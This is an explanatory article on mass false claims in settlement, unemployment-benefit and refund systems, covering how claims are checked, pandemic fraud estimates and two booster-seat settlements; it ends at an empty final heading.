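# Mass fraudulent claims filed by bots and AI agents in settlement, benefit and refund systems

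## How claims are filed, checked and paid

Mass claims fraud is the filing of very large numbers of false claims with an organisation that pays people who submit a form. Courts use such forms to distribute money from lawsuit settlements, governments use them to pay unemployment benefit, student aid and tax refunds, and shops use them to refund customers. Since 2020 several of these payers have received hundreds of thousands of false claims, and some have received millions. Companies that process the claims say automated programs filed many of them. There is much less evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) did the filing, and some lawyers and administrators infer AI use from the volume alone.

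A claimant is the person, real or invented, in whose name someone files a claim. The filer may be someone else, such as a thief who uses a stranger's name without the stranger ever finding out.

Claims go through much the same stages everywhere, though who handles each stage varies a good deal. People learn that money is available, and someone fills in a form. The payer checks whether the claimant qualifies, and may also check whether the claimant exists and is the one named on the form. Money then goes to a payout destination, meaning a bank account, digital wallet or postal address.

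### Who runs each step

In a class action, a few people sue a company on behalf of everyone it harmed in the same way. Most such cases settle before trial, and a judge has to approve the settlement. The judge must also order the best practicable notice to class members, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff study of 149 settlements. In practice that means a letter or email to members whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort, and advertisements where addresses are missing. If the defendant's records show who bought what, members can receive cheques without filing a claim. In most consumer cases the records are too incomplete for that, so members have to file.

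The court appoints a claims administrator, a company that notifies class members, judges their claims and pays them. Its staff compare each form and any supporting documents with the terms of the settlement. They can approve the claim, reject it or ask the claimant for more information.

Judges have some control over how claims are handled. The *Judges’ Class Action Notice and Claims Process Checklist and Plain Language Guide* (2010), from the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, advises them to ask whether the safeguards against fraud are sufficient. It also suggests that they monitor the process through a special master (a supervisor whom the court appoints) or full reports of the claims made. Since December 2018, Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions, has required judges to weigh a settlement's method of processing claims before they approve it. According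 to the drafting committee's note to the *2018-2019 Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure Approved*, the method should "deter or defeat unjustified claims", but judges should also watch for a process that is "unduly demanding".

Settlement administrators often do little to check claimants' identities. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission examined 58 claim forms, nearly all from settlements of 2013 to 2015, and found that 80% requested no sensitive personal information. Some 52% requested only contact details, such as a name, an email address and a postal address, and no documents. With only contact details, an administrator can look for duplicates and compare the name with the defendant's customer list, if there is one. But the administrator has little information for identity proofing, which means checking that a claimant is the real person they say they are, usually by documents,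 records or a face match.

Benefit agencies are better placed to check claims because they have their own records. In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance programme under federal guidelines. Workers who lose their jobs contact the agency without being sent a notice. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, the agency checks the worker's wages or time worked in a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, and the reason the job ended. Staff in Nebraska may need up to 21 days to verify this information before they send a decision letter, according to the Nebraska Department of Labor's *What to Expect After You File*. Both the worker and the former employer, whose taxes pay for the benefit in most states, can appeal. A false claim in the name of someone who still has a job can therefore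 reach someone with a reason to object.

Agencies check identity separately. The California EDD's *After you Filed* explains that the agency asks applicants to verify their identity when it cannot confirm it immediately. Many states now verify every applicant's identity, according to the think tank The Century Foundation. They also search databases for people who collect in another state, are in prison or have gone back to work. Agencies pay in instalments, and claimants must certify every week or two that they still qualify, which gives the agency several chances to stop a false claim after the first payment.

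In retail refunds, the company that sold the goods also holds the order record, decides the claim and sends the money back. The traditional check is the returned item itself, but many retailers now waive it because reselling a returned product often brings in less than it costs to handle. Roddel (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 500 retail executives in which 59% used such "returnless returns", up from 26% a year earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that some retailers consider how much a customer is likely to spend over the years before making the offer. Amazon told the magazine that it refunds without a return on a "very small number" of items and that it was monitoring for signs of fraud. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) estimates that 9% of all returns are fraudulent, out of a projected $849.9 billion for the year. The 9% includes all return fraud,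 whether a person or a program filed the claim.

### Payment on the claimant's word

Under self-certification, payers pay claims based on the claimant's own statement of eligibility, without requiring documents or checking records. They had reasons for doing this, though it looks careless in hindsight.

A clerk who spent ten minutes checking a claim for a few dollars could easily cost more than the claim is worth. Chiodo (2024), in *Attack of the Bots*, an article for the Ontario Bar Association, describes the old reasoning about such claims as "why bother committing fraud for $5?" That reasoning holds when one person files one claim, but Chiodo points out that automation multiplies the $5 by tens or hundreds of thousands, and that digital payment removes the trouble of cashing the proceeds. A senior executive at a Canadian administrator told her that digital payments had worked "like gasoline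 on a bonfire".

Many honest claimants also have no documents to submit, since few people keep a shampoo receipt for three years. The Federal Judicial Center warns judges against demanding proof that class members are unlikely to have kept. Only 5% of the forms in the Federal Trade Commission study required original receipts or a notary. Courts also had reason to ask for less because so few class members filed claims. Lawyers writing on the Class Defense Blog in 2024 say that judges pressed for online forms and fewer documents to raise participation, and that signatures under penalty of perjury became less common. These lawyers represent defendants, who gain from stricter forms, but their account of the trend matches Chiodo's.

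It is doubtful that the perjury wording ever kept false claims out, since a filer using an invented name has little to fear from a perjury charge. The evidence on its effect is weak. About half of the 58 forms had the wording. When the commission's staff compared 51 cases, forms with it had a claims rate (the share of notified people who file) 2.8 percentage points lower. That difference was well within chance, and the margin of error ran from a fall of nine points to a rise of three. A commentator in Bloomberg Law concluded that the wording probably discourages neither valid nor fraudulent claims, but the data can't support the conclusion about fraudulent claims because the staff counted all claims together.

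Benefit agencies are under pressure to pay quickly because people who have just lost their wages need money for rent. Each added check delays payment. The federal goal is for states to issue payments within 14 days, but when claims surged in 2020, Ohio took more than 70 days to process nearly half of its first payments, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal oversight body.

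Self-certified claims vary in how much the payer takes on trust. A retailer that refunds a broken lamp without seeing it still knows that the customer bought the lamp, so it trusts the customer only about the breakage. A settlement administrator with no customer list also has to trust the claimant about the purchase.

### Who bears the cost

Who bears the loss from false claims depends on the type of settlement, as Foley & Lardner's *A Trap for the Unwary* explains. In a per-claim settlement, the defendant pays a set sum for every valid claim, so each false claim that gets through adds to the defendant's bill. In a fixed-fund settlement, the defendant pays one set sum, which the administrator divides among the valid claims, so each false claim that gets through reduces the honest claimants' shares.

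How a settlement is funded affects who has a reason to look for fraud. A defendant that pays per claim will contest doubtful claims, returning to court if necessary. For example, a settlement with a maker of children's booster seats came to a halt in December 2023 after claims exceeded the number of seats ever sold by millions. A defendant that has paid into a fixed fund owes the same amount whoever collects it. Class members each lose a few dollars to the fraud and have no way of knowing it, so they depend on the administrator, their own lawyers and the judge to catch it.

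Some fixed funds cap what each claimant can receive, which often leaves money over. False claims then reduce other claimants' payments only if there are enough of them to use up that surplus.

Outside the courts, it is simpler to tell who loses money to false claims. False unemployment claims take money from a fund that employers pay for through taxes, at least in most states, and false refund claims cost the retailer.

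### Who files

A bot is a program that submits forms by following a fixed script. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can read pages, fill in forms, write documents and adapt its steps to a goal. Paid human filers submit forms by hand, for a wage or a fee per form. Any of them can file under any name. A stolen identity uses a real person's details without consent, while a synthetic identity combines real and invented details to create a new person. Some people file false claims in their own names, such as someone who sees a settlement on social media and files one claim for a product they never bought.

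The payer sees a completed form, a network address, some data about the device and a payout destination, which is seldom enough to tell who or what filled in the form. In one California settlement, nearly 5,500 claims came from a single network address and nearly 1,000 from the address of one single-family home. Foley & Lardner gives this as an example of people using AI and bots. The claims were filed in bulk, but a script or a room full of paid people could have done that, and the court filing dates from November 2017, years before AI agents could file claims.

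Bulk filing can also be legitimate. In *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration*, Lewis (2026), who works at the claims administrator Kroll, describes a range of bulk filers, from large law firms that file for pension funds to bots with made-up identities. Between them are consumer apps that search a user's email or bank account for settlements and file on the user's behalf for a fee. Lewis writes that administrators often see an app's claims arrive as large numbers of standard forms from a few devices or network addresses, and that many of these claims are valid. Fraudsters sometimes use the same apps as cover.

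Other false claims, according to lawyers on the Class Defense Blog, arrive from apparently unrelated addresses, with individual details and fake proofs of purchase. Language models make this variety easier to produce. According to FRT Services' *Class Action Administration Challenges, Part 1*, they can draft plausible declarations, vary the answers between forms and attempt to fabricate the brokerage statements that administrators request as proof. This describes what the models can do. To show that an AI agent filed a particular claim, an investigator would normally need evidence from the filer's side, such as a seized computer or a confession, and few payers ever get that.

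### What a filter lets through

Payers can rarely identify who filed a claim, so they sort claims by how suspicious they look. Any such filter produces both false positives, which are honest claims the payer treats as fraud, and false negatives, which are false claims the payer pays.

Suppose a good filter passes 95% of honest claims and 2% of false ones. The table shows the results for a settlement with 100,000 honest claims and either 900,000 or 9.9 million false ones. The last two rows give dollar amounts, assuming $20 per valid claim in a per-claim settlement and a $2 million fund in a fixed-fund one.

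| | 900,000 false claims | 9.9 million false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims paid | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Honest claims refused (false positives) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| False claims paid (false negatives) | 18,000 | 198,000 |
| False share of paid claims | 16% | 68% |
| Share of all claims refused | 89% | 97% |
| Per-claim: cost of false claims to the defendant | $360,000 | $3.96 million |
| Fixed-fund: each claimant's share | $17.70 | $6.83 |

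The filter is equally accurate in both columns. The increase in false claims alone raises the fraudulent share of payments from a tolerable level to two in three. With H honest claims and F false ones, that share is 0.02F / (0.95H + 0.02F), which reaches one half when false claims outnumber honest ones by 47.5 to 1.

The share of claims refused rises from 89% to 97% while the payments get worse, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a settlement's money went to the right people. One real case, a settlement over an eyelash serum, comes close to the second column. It drew 6,526,866 claims, of which the administrator accepted just under 200,000, according to Foley & Lardner. A National Law Review writer, citing Reuters, gives about 110,000 for what appears to be the same case. On either count the administrator refused at least 97% of claims, and neither count measures how many of the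 accepted claims were false. By comparison, administrators in the Federal Trade Commission's sample, mostly from 2013 to 2015, approved a median of 93% of claims.

To get back to 16% in the second column, the administrator would have to cut the pass rate for false claims by a factor of eleven, from 2% to about 0.18%. Stricter filters usually reject more honest claims as well. If the tighter filter passed 80% of honest claims, it would turn away 20,000 real class members, up from 5,000 under the old one. The administrator CPT Group reports that judges at several fairness hearings have questioned whether fraud detection tools excluded legitimate claims. BrownGreer, another administrator, advises the parties to weigh the benefit on offer against the burden that safeguards put on real claimants.

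In practice an administrator does not know its own 95% and 2%. It would have to investigate a sample of accepted and refused claims to estimate them, and the estimates can quickly go out of date. JD Supra quotes Cameron Azari of the administrator Epiq describing cases in 2024 that received a dozen claims in the first week, 70,000 in the second and 350,000 in the third. A filter tuned on the first week's dozen would be screening a quite different mix two weeks later.

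## Pandemic unemployment benefits in the United States, 2020 to 2021

US states paid about $888 billion in unemployment benefits between March 2020 and September 2021, most of it federal money. Congress's auditors estimate that 11% to 15% of the total was lost to fraud. For nine months, the emergency programmes paid millions of people without the usual check against wage records or with a former employer.

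### Why false claims were easy to file and worth filing

The CARES Act, which became law on March 27, 2020, added three programmes to ordinary unemployment insurance. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered people who did not qualify for ordinary benefits, mainly the self-employed, contractors and people with short work histories. Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation added $600 a week until the end of July 2020 and $300 a week from that December. The third programme gave extra weeks to people who had used up their ordinary benefits.

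To claim the benefit for the self-employed, people self-certified that they were out of work for one of 11 pandemic-related reasons, and the state paid its minimum weekly benefit on that basis. Anyone who wanted more had 21 days to send evidence of income, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic*. States could check little of this themselves, because their wage data comes from a tax system that doesn't cover the self-employed.

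The supplement made even a minimum claim valuable, since anyone entitled to $1 of benefit for a week received the full supplement. Claimants could also backdate their claims, so someone who filed in early June 2020 for the previous eight weeks could receive $4,800 in supplements alone. *COVID-19* (2022), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, examined payments in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan. Its estimates for the four states work out at about $9,000 for each likely false claim, while a class action settlement might pay $5 or $20.

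State agencies were poorly prepared for the surge in claims. Claims had been so low before the pandemic that many agencies had their smallest staffs since the 1970s. In the first three months they had to process 15 times as many claims as a year earlier. Some ran old computer systems that could not handle the volume and did not connect easily to the national database for spotting suspicious claims. Federal officials told auditors that a new benefit normally takes 30 to 48 months to launch. Massachusetts had two weeks to build its system for the self-employed, and did not finish the part that records overpayments until July 2021.

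Federal guidance to states put speed first. The Labor Department encouraged them to drop the usual unpaid first week, which had given agencies time to look for fraud, and the CARES Act covered the cost for those that did. Many agencies moved fraud investigators to processing claims, and the department suspended one of its main oversight tools for the first three months. Even so, at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for their money, so it is hard to argue that agencies should simply have slowed down.

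### The checks Congress added in December 2020

The Continued Assistance Act of December 27, 2020, required identity checks for new applicants to the programme for the self-employed. It also required proof of past or planned work and limited the backdating of claims, according to an audit of the programme, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023). Some states introduced face-match checks, which compare an applicant's photograph with an identity document.

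States had probably paid out most of the money by then. The four states in the 2022 audit had paid $71.7 billion in supplements and benefits for the self-employed by September 30, 2020. By March 14, 2021, eleven weeks after the Act, all the states together had drawn $472.2 billion for the three new programmes. The national total before the Act lies between those figures, probably much nearer the second. In Utah and South Dakota, payments from January to March 2021 were 11% and 15% of what the agencies had paid up to that point, according to quarterly figures in *COVID-19* (2025), a Department of Labor Office of Inspector General audit of claims with suspicious email addresses. Both states are small, and the share may have been higher elsewhere.

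States applied the new rules unevenly. The inspector general reviewed 40 claims for the self-employed benefit from January to March 2021, ten from each of four states, and found that 22 of the claimants had received money improperly. Agencies had paid 18 people without the work documents that the Act now required, and seven whose identity they could not verify. Improper payments came to 43% of the dollars, about the same as the 42.4% the office found for 2020. The auditors chose the 40 claims by judgement, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a quick improvement.

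### Four risk signals

The inspector general's office searched state claims data for four patterns it calls high-risk areas. In September 2022, it estimated that states had paid $45.6 billion on claims matching those patterns.

- **Multistate numbers.** Just under $29 billion went to claims whose Social Security number also appeared on claims in other states. A worker may claim in only one state for any given week.
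- **Suspicious email accounts.** About $16.3 billion went to claims with an email domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) that investigators had linked to earlier fraud.
- **Prisoners' numbers.** $267.3 million went to claims in the numbers of federal prisoners, who are not normally available for work.
- **Dead people's numbers.** About $139.5 million went to claims in the numbers of people listed as dead. The Washington Times (2022) gives the count as 205,766 claims, which makes the average payment about $680.

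Counts of claims are harder to find for the other three signals. The Integrity Data Hub, the national database that states share, flagged multistate matches 1,232,628 times and suspicious email domains 291,844 times between March and October 2020. These figures count alerts from a separate system, and one claim can set off several.

Sources disagree about the period the $45.6 billion covers. Luhby and Lobosco of CNN say it covers March 2020 through April 2022, and that an earlier alert found $16 billion for March through October 2020. The inspector general's later audits give March through October 2020 as the period for each signal's amount. The CNN dates fit better with the earlier alert.

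Some signals are also stronger evidence of fraud than others. A prisoner's Social Security number on a claim is strong grounds for suspicion, though either the prisoner or an identity thief may have filed it. A number used on claims in two states could belong to someone who moved, or who worked in both and misunderstood the rule. An email domain with a bad record may also have honest users.

### What the flagged claims turned out to be

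Between August 2025 and June 2026 the inspector general published four audits, each covering one signal: Social Security numbers used in several states (*COVID-19*, 2025), dead people's numbers (*COVID-19*, 2025), and both suspicious email addresses and prisoners' numbers (*COVID-19*, 2026). For each audit, accounting firms working for the office chose the ten state agencies with the highest flagged payments per claimant, so the ten differed between audits. They drew a random sample of flagged claimants from each agency and asked the agency whether each claim had been fraudulent.

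| Signal | Claimants sampled | Benefits paid to them | Amount states confirmed as fraud | Claimants states confirmed as fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate numbers | 181 | $1,630,235 | $404,288 (25%) | 46 |
| Dead people's numbers | 185 | $586,782 | $302,686 (52%) | 157 |
| Suspicious emails | 168 | $591,045 | $83,376 (14%) | 106 |
| Prisoners' numbers | 160 | $684,475 | $135,642 (20%) | 90 |

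Across the four samples of flagged claims, the states confirmed fraud in $925,992 of $3,492,537, or 27%. Among claims flagged for suspicious emails, six dollars in seven had gone to people the states judged legitimate.

States confirmed 399 of the 694 sampled claimants, or 57%, as fraudulent. This is higher than the share of dollars because agencies had stopped many of the false claims before paying much or anything on them. Hawaii paid nothing to its ten sampled claimants, all of whom it judged fraudulent, and Utah paid nothing to its ten. The flags were therefore better at finding false claims than the dollar figures suggest. But the $45.6 billion is a total of money paid, so the dollar share is the right one to apply to it.

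When states confirmed fraud in a flagged claim, the reason often differed from the one behind the flag. States recorded only six of the 46 fraudulent claimants in the multistate sample as having filed in several states, and only one of the 90 in the prisoner sample as involving a prisoner's number. They recorded the rest under headings such as identity theft or suspicious bank details. These labels overlap, because a thief who uses one stolen number in five states has committed both identity theft and multistate fraud.

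Scaling these percentages up would be a mistake because the samples were not meant for that. Applying each percentage to its signal's total would give a little under $10 billion of the $45.6 billion, but the inspector general chose agencies with unusually high payments. In the sample of dead people's numbers, the average was about $3,170 per claimant, nearly five times the national average per claim.

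The states' findings are also uncertain, because the auditors did not check whether they were correct and some agencies had done little to investigate. California and Florida had not adopted the national cross-check for multistate claims. Wisconsin told the auditors that it never received the list of flagged dead people's numbers, and Mississippi did not open its copy before the link expired. Iowa, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands cleared all 30 of their multistate claimants, while Florida confirmed fraud in nine of 11. Some of that difference may come from how thoroughly each agency investigated.

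For these reasons, the true amount of fraud could be higher or lower than the confirmed amounts. Some cleared claimants may be thieves whom nobody investigated, and a few of those confirmed as fraudulent may be honest people with a mismatched record. The Labor Department could not tell, because it never asked states to report the results of their investigations. It judged the Integrity Data Hub by how many claims states submitted and how many the hub flagged, and did not track how many flagged claims were fraudulent.

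### Estimates of the total loss

Estimates of the loss range from about $5 billion to $191 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | Fraud that states confirmed and reported | Case by case |
| $45.6 billion | Payments on claims that matched a risk signal | Data matching |
| $55.8 billion | All overpayments that states found, including the $5.3 billion of fraud | Case by case |
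| Over $60 billion | Fraud | Low end of the ordinary programme's 2021 fraud rate, applied to pandemic benefits |
| $100 billion to $135 billion | Fraud | Sampling and a statistical model |
| $191 billion | All improper payments | The ordinary programme's 2022 error rate, applied to $888 billion |

The Labor Department's inspector general estimated that $191 billion in unemployment benefits could have been paid improperly, with a "significant portion" due to fraud. Members of Congress often quote this figure, which the office calculated by multiplying $888 billion by the department's improper payment rate for fiscal year 2022, 21.52%.

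Improper payments are a much wider category than fraud, including underpayments and any payment that a reviewer cannot confirm as valid. In the inspector general's sample of 214 claims from four states, 47 claimants were not available for work or had not certified that they were, and 28 had not recertified that the pandemic caused their unemployment. Some of them may have been eligible for everything they received. The inspector general estimated that 42.4% of the money in those states was improperly paid and 13.8% went to likely fraudsters. Before the pandemic, the department's own estimates for the same states averaged 15.6% and 2.8%.

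The $191 billion estimate of improper payments may well be too low. Its 21.52% rate comes from checks on the ordinary programme, but the department later estimated a rate of 35.9% for the benefit for the self-employed. Applying that higher rate to the roughly $130 billion this benefit paid would add about $19 billion.

The best-known estimate of fraud alone is $100 billion to $135 billion for April 2020 to May 2023, from *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's summary of the method describes statistical sampling and imputation, which means filling gaps in the data with predicted values. The estimate replaced an earlier figure of over $60 billion, which GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* had advised treating with caution because it assumed that the pandemic programmes had at least the fraud rate of the ordinary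 one. Between these two estimates, the inspector general estimated that over $76 billion probably went to fraudsters, according to RealClearPolicy's *Up to 135 billion in pandemic unemployment fraud and still counting* (2023).

The Labor Department objected that GAO's model "likely overestimates" fraud and criticised its sampling, as Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports. The department did not dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic. The four-state audit gives its objection a little support. The audit found a fraud rate of 13.8%, within GAO's national range of 11% to 15%, but the inspector general chose the states partly for their risk and examined the months and programmes with the weakest checks. One would therefore expect a lower rate nationally. However, the 13.8% is based on only 25 likely false claims, so it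 could easily be off by several percentage points.

The true figure is uncertain, but the $5.3 billion that all the states together reported to the department is far too small. California alone reported $11 billion in confirmed fraud in 2021, about twice that total, and another $20 billion in possible fraud, according to AEI's *Pandemic unemployment fraud data continue to amaze*, a think-tank commentary.

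The suspicious-email audit gives several reasons why the states' reports were incomplete. Maine, Pennsylvania and Virginia recorded an overpayment to an impostor only if they identified the impostor, because their systems would otherwise have attached the debt to the victim's Social Security number. New Jersey reported no fraudulent overpayments in the self-employed benefit for 28 of 30 months, which its officials blamed on an outdated computer system. Understaffed agencies put off investigations, so a report of zero fraud in 2020 often meant that an agency had not yet investigated.

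### How much of the filing was automated

People filed false claims in bulk. In a four-state audit, the inspector general found 951 claims in 28 states linked to the likely fraudsters and apparent identity thefts in the audit's sample. Agencies blocked 495 of them and paid $7.1 million on the other 456. Investigators treated signs such as several claims from one physical address as evidence of fraud.

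The evidence that bots filed the claims is much weaker. Claims that share an email domain or use one number in nine states could come from a person with a spreadsheet as easily as from a script. None of the four risk signals covers how fast someone completed a form or what device sent it, the measurements most likely to distinguish a program from a person. The Labor Department lists suspicious devices among 18 fraud risks in unemployment insurance but has not given a count of claims for that risk.

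Prosecutors have mostly described fraud carried out by people. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee mentions no bots in its review of court documents and press releases from 45 cases between April and December 2020. The filers used stolen identities in 35 cases, conspired with at least one other person in 29, and used the same details in more than one state in 11. In the largest case, eight people near Atlanta took over $30 million. A healthcare worker sold patients' details to the others, who filed in the patients' names. In another case, the filer used one stolen identity in nine states and recruited others to collect the debit cards from addresses the group controlled.

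Court cases are a skewed sample, though. Someone who has a debit card mailed to a house in Georgia is easier to catch than someone abroad. Minnesota officials told auditors that they could not track the unknown people behind impostor claims, most of whom were probably outside the state. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that more than 1,000 people had been charged by September 2022, and the total had passed 1,200 by January 2023. The office estimated that there were 1.1 million likely false claims in just four states over six months.

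The 1.1 million claims do not by themselves prove automation, because people could have filed them by hand. If each claim took half an hour, the total would be 550,000 hours, or about 550 people working full time for six months. Certifying every week or two would add to the work, but even three times as many hours would need fewer than 2,000 people over the same period. At roughly $9,000 a claim, fraudsters could easily have afforded to pay them. Some filers very probably used scripts, since bots that fill in web forms were common by 2020, but no public figure shows how many did.

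AI agents can have committed almost none of this fraud, because they were not in general use in 2020 or 2021. The losses show how much money bulk filers could take with older methods when a payer accepted their claims without checking them.

### What states recovered and what they forgave

By May 2023 states had recovered about $6.8 billion in overpayments, of which $1.2 billion was fraudulent, according to GAO. That $1.2 billion is nearly a quarter of the fraud states had confirmed, but about 1% of GAO's estimate of total fraud. Overpayments to honest claimants are much easier to collect, because states know who they are and can deduct the money from later benefits.

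The Department of Labor later announced that it had helped recover $520 million in suspected fraudulent payments through Maryland, more than two-fifths of what all the states had recovered from fraud by May 2023. Thieves had used stolen identities to claim the money. The department has since issued guidance on how states should process such sums and return them to the state and federal governments.

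States also chose not to recover some of the money. The December 2020 Act let them waive repayment for people who had received too much through no fault of their own, but some states also waived it on claims with clear signs of fraud. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the inspector general singled out Michigan and Massachusetts, which had waived repayment on claims with stolen Social Security numbers, or with email and postal addresses that recurred in other fraud cases. Michigan had already confirmed that one of these applications was fraudulent. The claimant had given an out-of-state Social Security number and an Alabama address, and had reported no earnings before the pandemic. Michigan had reason to be wary of accusing people, since its automated fraud system had wrongly penalised thousands of claimants between 2013 and 2015, but that hardly explains forgiving a fraud it had confirmed.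 The inspector general blamed poor decisions and antiquated systems. The exact amount forgiven will probably never be known, but it could be billions of dollars.

Many states limit by law how long an agency has to reopen an old decision, and in December 2023 the Labor Department allowed states to apply these limits to the federally funded pandemic benefits. Once the limit has passed, an agency may no longer review the claim, even to record whether it was fraudulent. The inspector general warned that this gives states little incentive to work through their backlogs.

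## Two booster seat settlements hit by false claims

Taxpayers bore most of the loss from false unemployment claims, but in a class action the settlement terms decide who bears it. Two settlements over children's booster seats are useful to compare because the products and complaints were almost the same. In both, parents said the company had marketed its seats as safe for children under 40 pounds and had made misleading claims about side-impact crashes. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Artsana, which sells the Chicco brand, agreed to pay a set sum for each seat, while Evenflo put $3.5 million into a fixed fund.

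### Artsana's set sum per seat

Artsana's *Stipulation of Settlement* (2023) with the parents promised $50 a seat to buyers with proof of purchase. Buyers without proof could get $25 if they correctly gave at least two of four kinds of detail, such as the model and colour, or the shop and the approximate date. An administrator can check a model name against a product list, but that doesn't show whether the claimant owned the seat. Artsana also agreed to pay for notifying buyers and processing claims, and the payment terms put no limit on the total.

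Buyers in Artsana's records received a notice with a personal ID and a confirmation code, according to ClassAction.org's *Everything You Need to Know About the Chicco KidFit Booster Seat Settlement*. Everyone else could file through an open form on the settlement website. The claims administrator, Angeion Group, advertised the settlement to the public with an offer of up to $50.

Artsana had sold about 875,000 of the seats. By the end of October 2023, it had received more than 3.3 million claims, according to court records cited by Jones (2024) in *US Class Action Settlements Flooded With Fraudulent Claims by Scammers*. The total later reached nearly 9 million. The table shows what Artsana would have owed if the administrator had approved every claim, assuming one seat per claim.

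| | Number | At $25 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every seat sold | 875,000 | $21.9 million | $43.75 million |
| Claims by end of October 2023 | 3.3 million | $82.5 million | $165 million |
| Claims in the end | about 9 million | $225 million | $450 million |

The $25 column is probably the better guide to the false claims, since people who never bought a seat have no genuine receipt, though forged receipts could have earned them $50. Artsana had presumably expected to pay far less than even the amounts in the first row, because most class members never file. If buyers had claimed for one seat in ten, Artsana would have paid about $4.4 million at $50 a seat.

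Artsana then urged the judge not to approve the settlement it had negotiated. Its lawyers told the court that "criminals targeted the claims process" with sophisticated methods. Nobody expected the administrator to approve every claim, but Artsana had to pay every claim it did approve, within 30 days of the settlement taking effect. The filter in the earlier example, which passes 2% of false claims, would have let through 178,000 of 8.9 million, at a cost of about $4.5 million. The agreement also kept claims open until 60 days after final approval, so an early approval would have given the filers two more months.

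The judge put the settlement on hold and told the lawyers to come back once they had sorted out the fraud. Angeion Group re-examined the claims with ClaimScore, which sells claim-scoring software. In an undated press release, Angeion said 8.9 million of the nearly 9 million claims were fraudulent. That leaves roughly 100,000 or fewer other claims, but the remainder is very uncertain because both figures are rounded.

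The two companies were announcing a partnership to sell fraud detection, so they had an incentive to report a large number, but the sales figure supports most of it. If each valid claim covers at least one seat, no more than 875,000 claims could be valid, so about 8.1 million of the 9 million had to be invalid regardless of what the software found. Some of those may have come from honest people who filed twice. Only the remaining 800,000 or so refusals depend on the reviewers' judgement, and most of those were probably right too, since it is very unlikely that every buyer filed.

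The hearing, first planned for October 12, 2023, took place on April 8, 2025. By then Artsana supported the settlement again, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. The judge approved the original 2023 agreement, so the parties seem to have dealt with the fraud by screening claims more strictly rather than by changing the value of a claim. He awarded the parents' lawyers $2.25 million, which Artsana had to pay on top of the claims. The order doesn't include the number of valid claims, and its only reference to fraud is a finding that there was none in the negotiations.

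If 100,000 claims survived, Artsana owed claimants between $2.5 million and $5 million. It also had to pay for reviewing the millions of false claims. Angeion's chief executive told Jones that administrators charge defendants more when there are more claims to review. Honest buyers had to wait longer because the hearing took place 18 months later than first planned.

### Evenflo's fixed fund

Evenflo and the parents who sued it agreed on terms in December 2024, a year after the Artsana settlement stopped. Martha Geer was one of the class's lawyers in both cases, so the parents' side knew what had happened to Artsana, though it is not public whether that shaped the terms. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) capped Evenflo's cash payment at $3.5 million. Valid claimants would share what remained after the lawyers' fees, the awards to the named parents and the administrator's costs.

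Buyers could submit a receipt, rely on Evenflo's own records, or swear that they had bought a seat and name the shop, its location, the approximate year and the colour. Foley & Lardner advises lawyers who do not require proof of purchase to demand at least a declaration under penalty of perjury. Requiring a sworn statement did not prevent large numbers of suspicious claims in the Evenflo settlement, though there is no way to tell how many more would have come without it.

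Epiq, the administrator, sent direct notices to 957,858 people whose contact details Evenflo had. They could claim through a "one-click" link with a unique code and skip the claim form. Everyone else filed through an open web form or on paper. By the November 24, 2025 deadline, Epiq had received 733,298 claims.

The published counts of valid claims differ by a factor of three. On February 2, 2026, the parents' lawyers told the judge in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Final Approval* (Chalos, Geer, Berman and colleagues, 2026) that about 239,606 claims had been "submitted and verified", including 31,823 through the one-click link. A footnote added that Epiq was still checking a large number of claims for fraud. Ten pages later, the lawyers gave the same number as the count of claims filed online, so it is unclear what the figure measured.

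*Evenflo Booster Seat Settlement Payments* (Levine, 2026), an article on a settlement news site, reports the lower count of 75,785 valid claims as of February 24. It attributes its figures to a supplemental declaration in the court record.

| How the claim arrived | Filed | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known buyer (code or match with records) | 34,731 | 34,731 | 100% |
| Open web form | 697,945 | 40,432 | 5.8% |
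| Paper form | 622 | 622 | 100% |
| Total | 733,298 | 75,785 | 10.3% |

The rows add up exactly, and the total filed matches the lawyers' figure. Levine does not explain why the count fell, but 239,606 was most likely an interim figure. Epiq tested claims against 30 indicators of fraud, and by late February it had refused every open web claim that showed three or more.

The lawyers had used the higher number to persuade the judge, calling 239,606 verified claims, eight opt-outs and no objections a positive response from the class. The response was still positive with 75,785 claims, about a third as many. Judge Denise Casper approved the settlement on February 25, one day after the date of the lower count, according to Hagens Berman, one of the law firms for the class.

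Known buyers filed fewer than 5% of all claims but 46% of the accepted ones. The codes therefore let Epiq accept a group of claims with little checking, and they saved those buyers from filling out a form. But few people used the codes. The 31,823 one-click claims equaled 3.3% of the direct notices, or 3.6% with claims from the other known buyers included.

That low rate is also the best evidence that most of the open web claims were false. Evenflo sold millions of seats over 15 years, so 733,298 claims is a possible total, unlike Artsana's 9 million. But at the same 3.6% rate, it would have taken about 19 million buyers without a notice to produce 697,945 claims. People who only saw an advertisement probably claim less often than people with a personal link, which would make that number even higher.

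No public evidence shows how the filers worked in either case. Artsana's lawyers referred to criminals and sophisticated methods, and Evenflo's opponents cited "indicia of fraud". Neither description establishes that bots or AI agents filed the claims. Experts told Jones in 2024 that false claims were coming more from groups of people using stolen identities and less from bots.

### What each honest buyer would get

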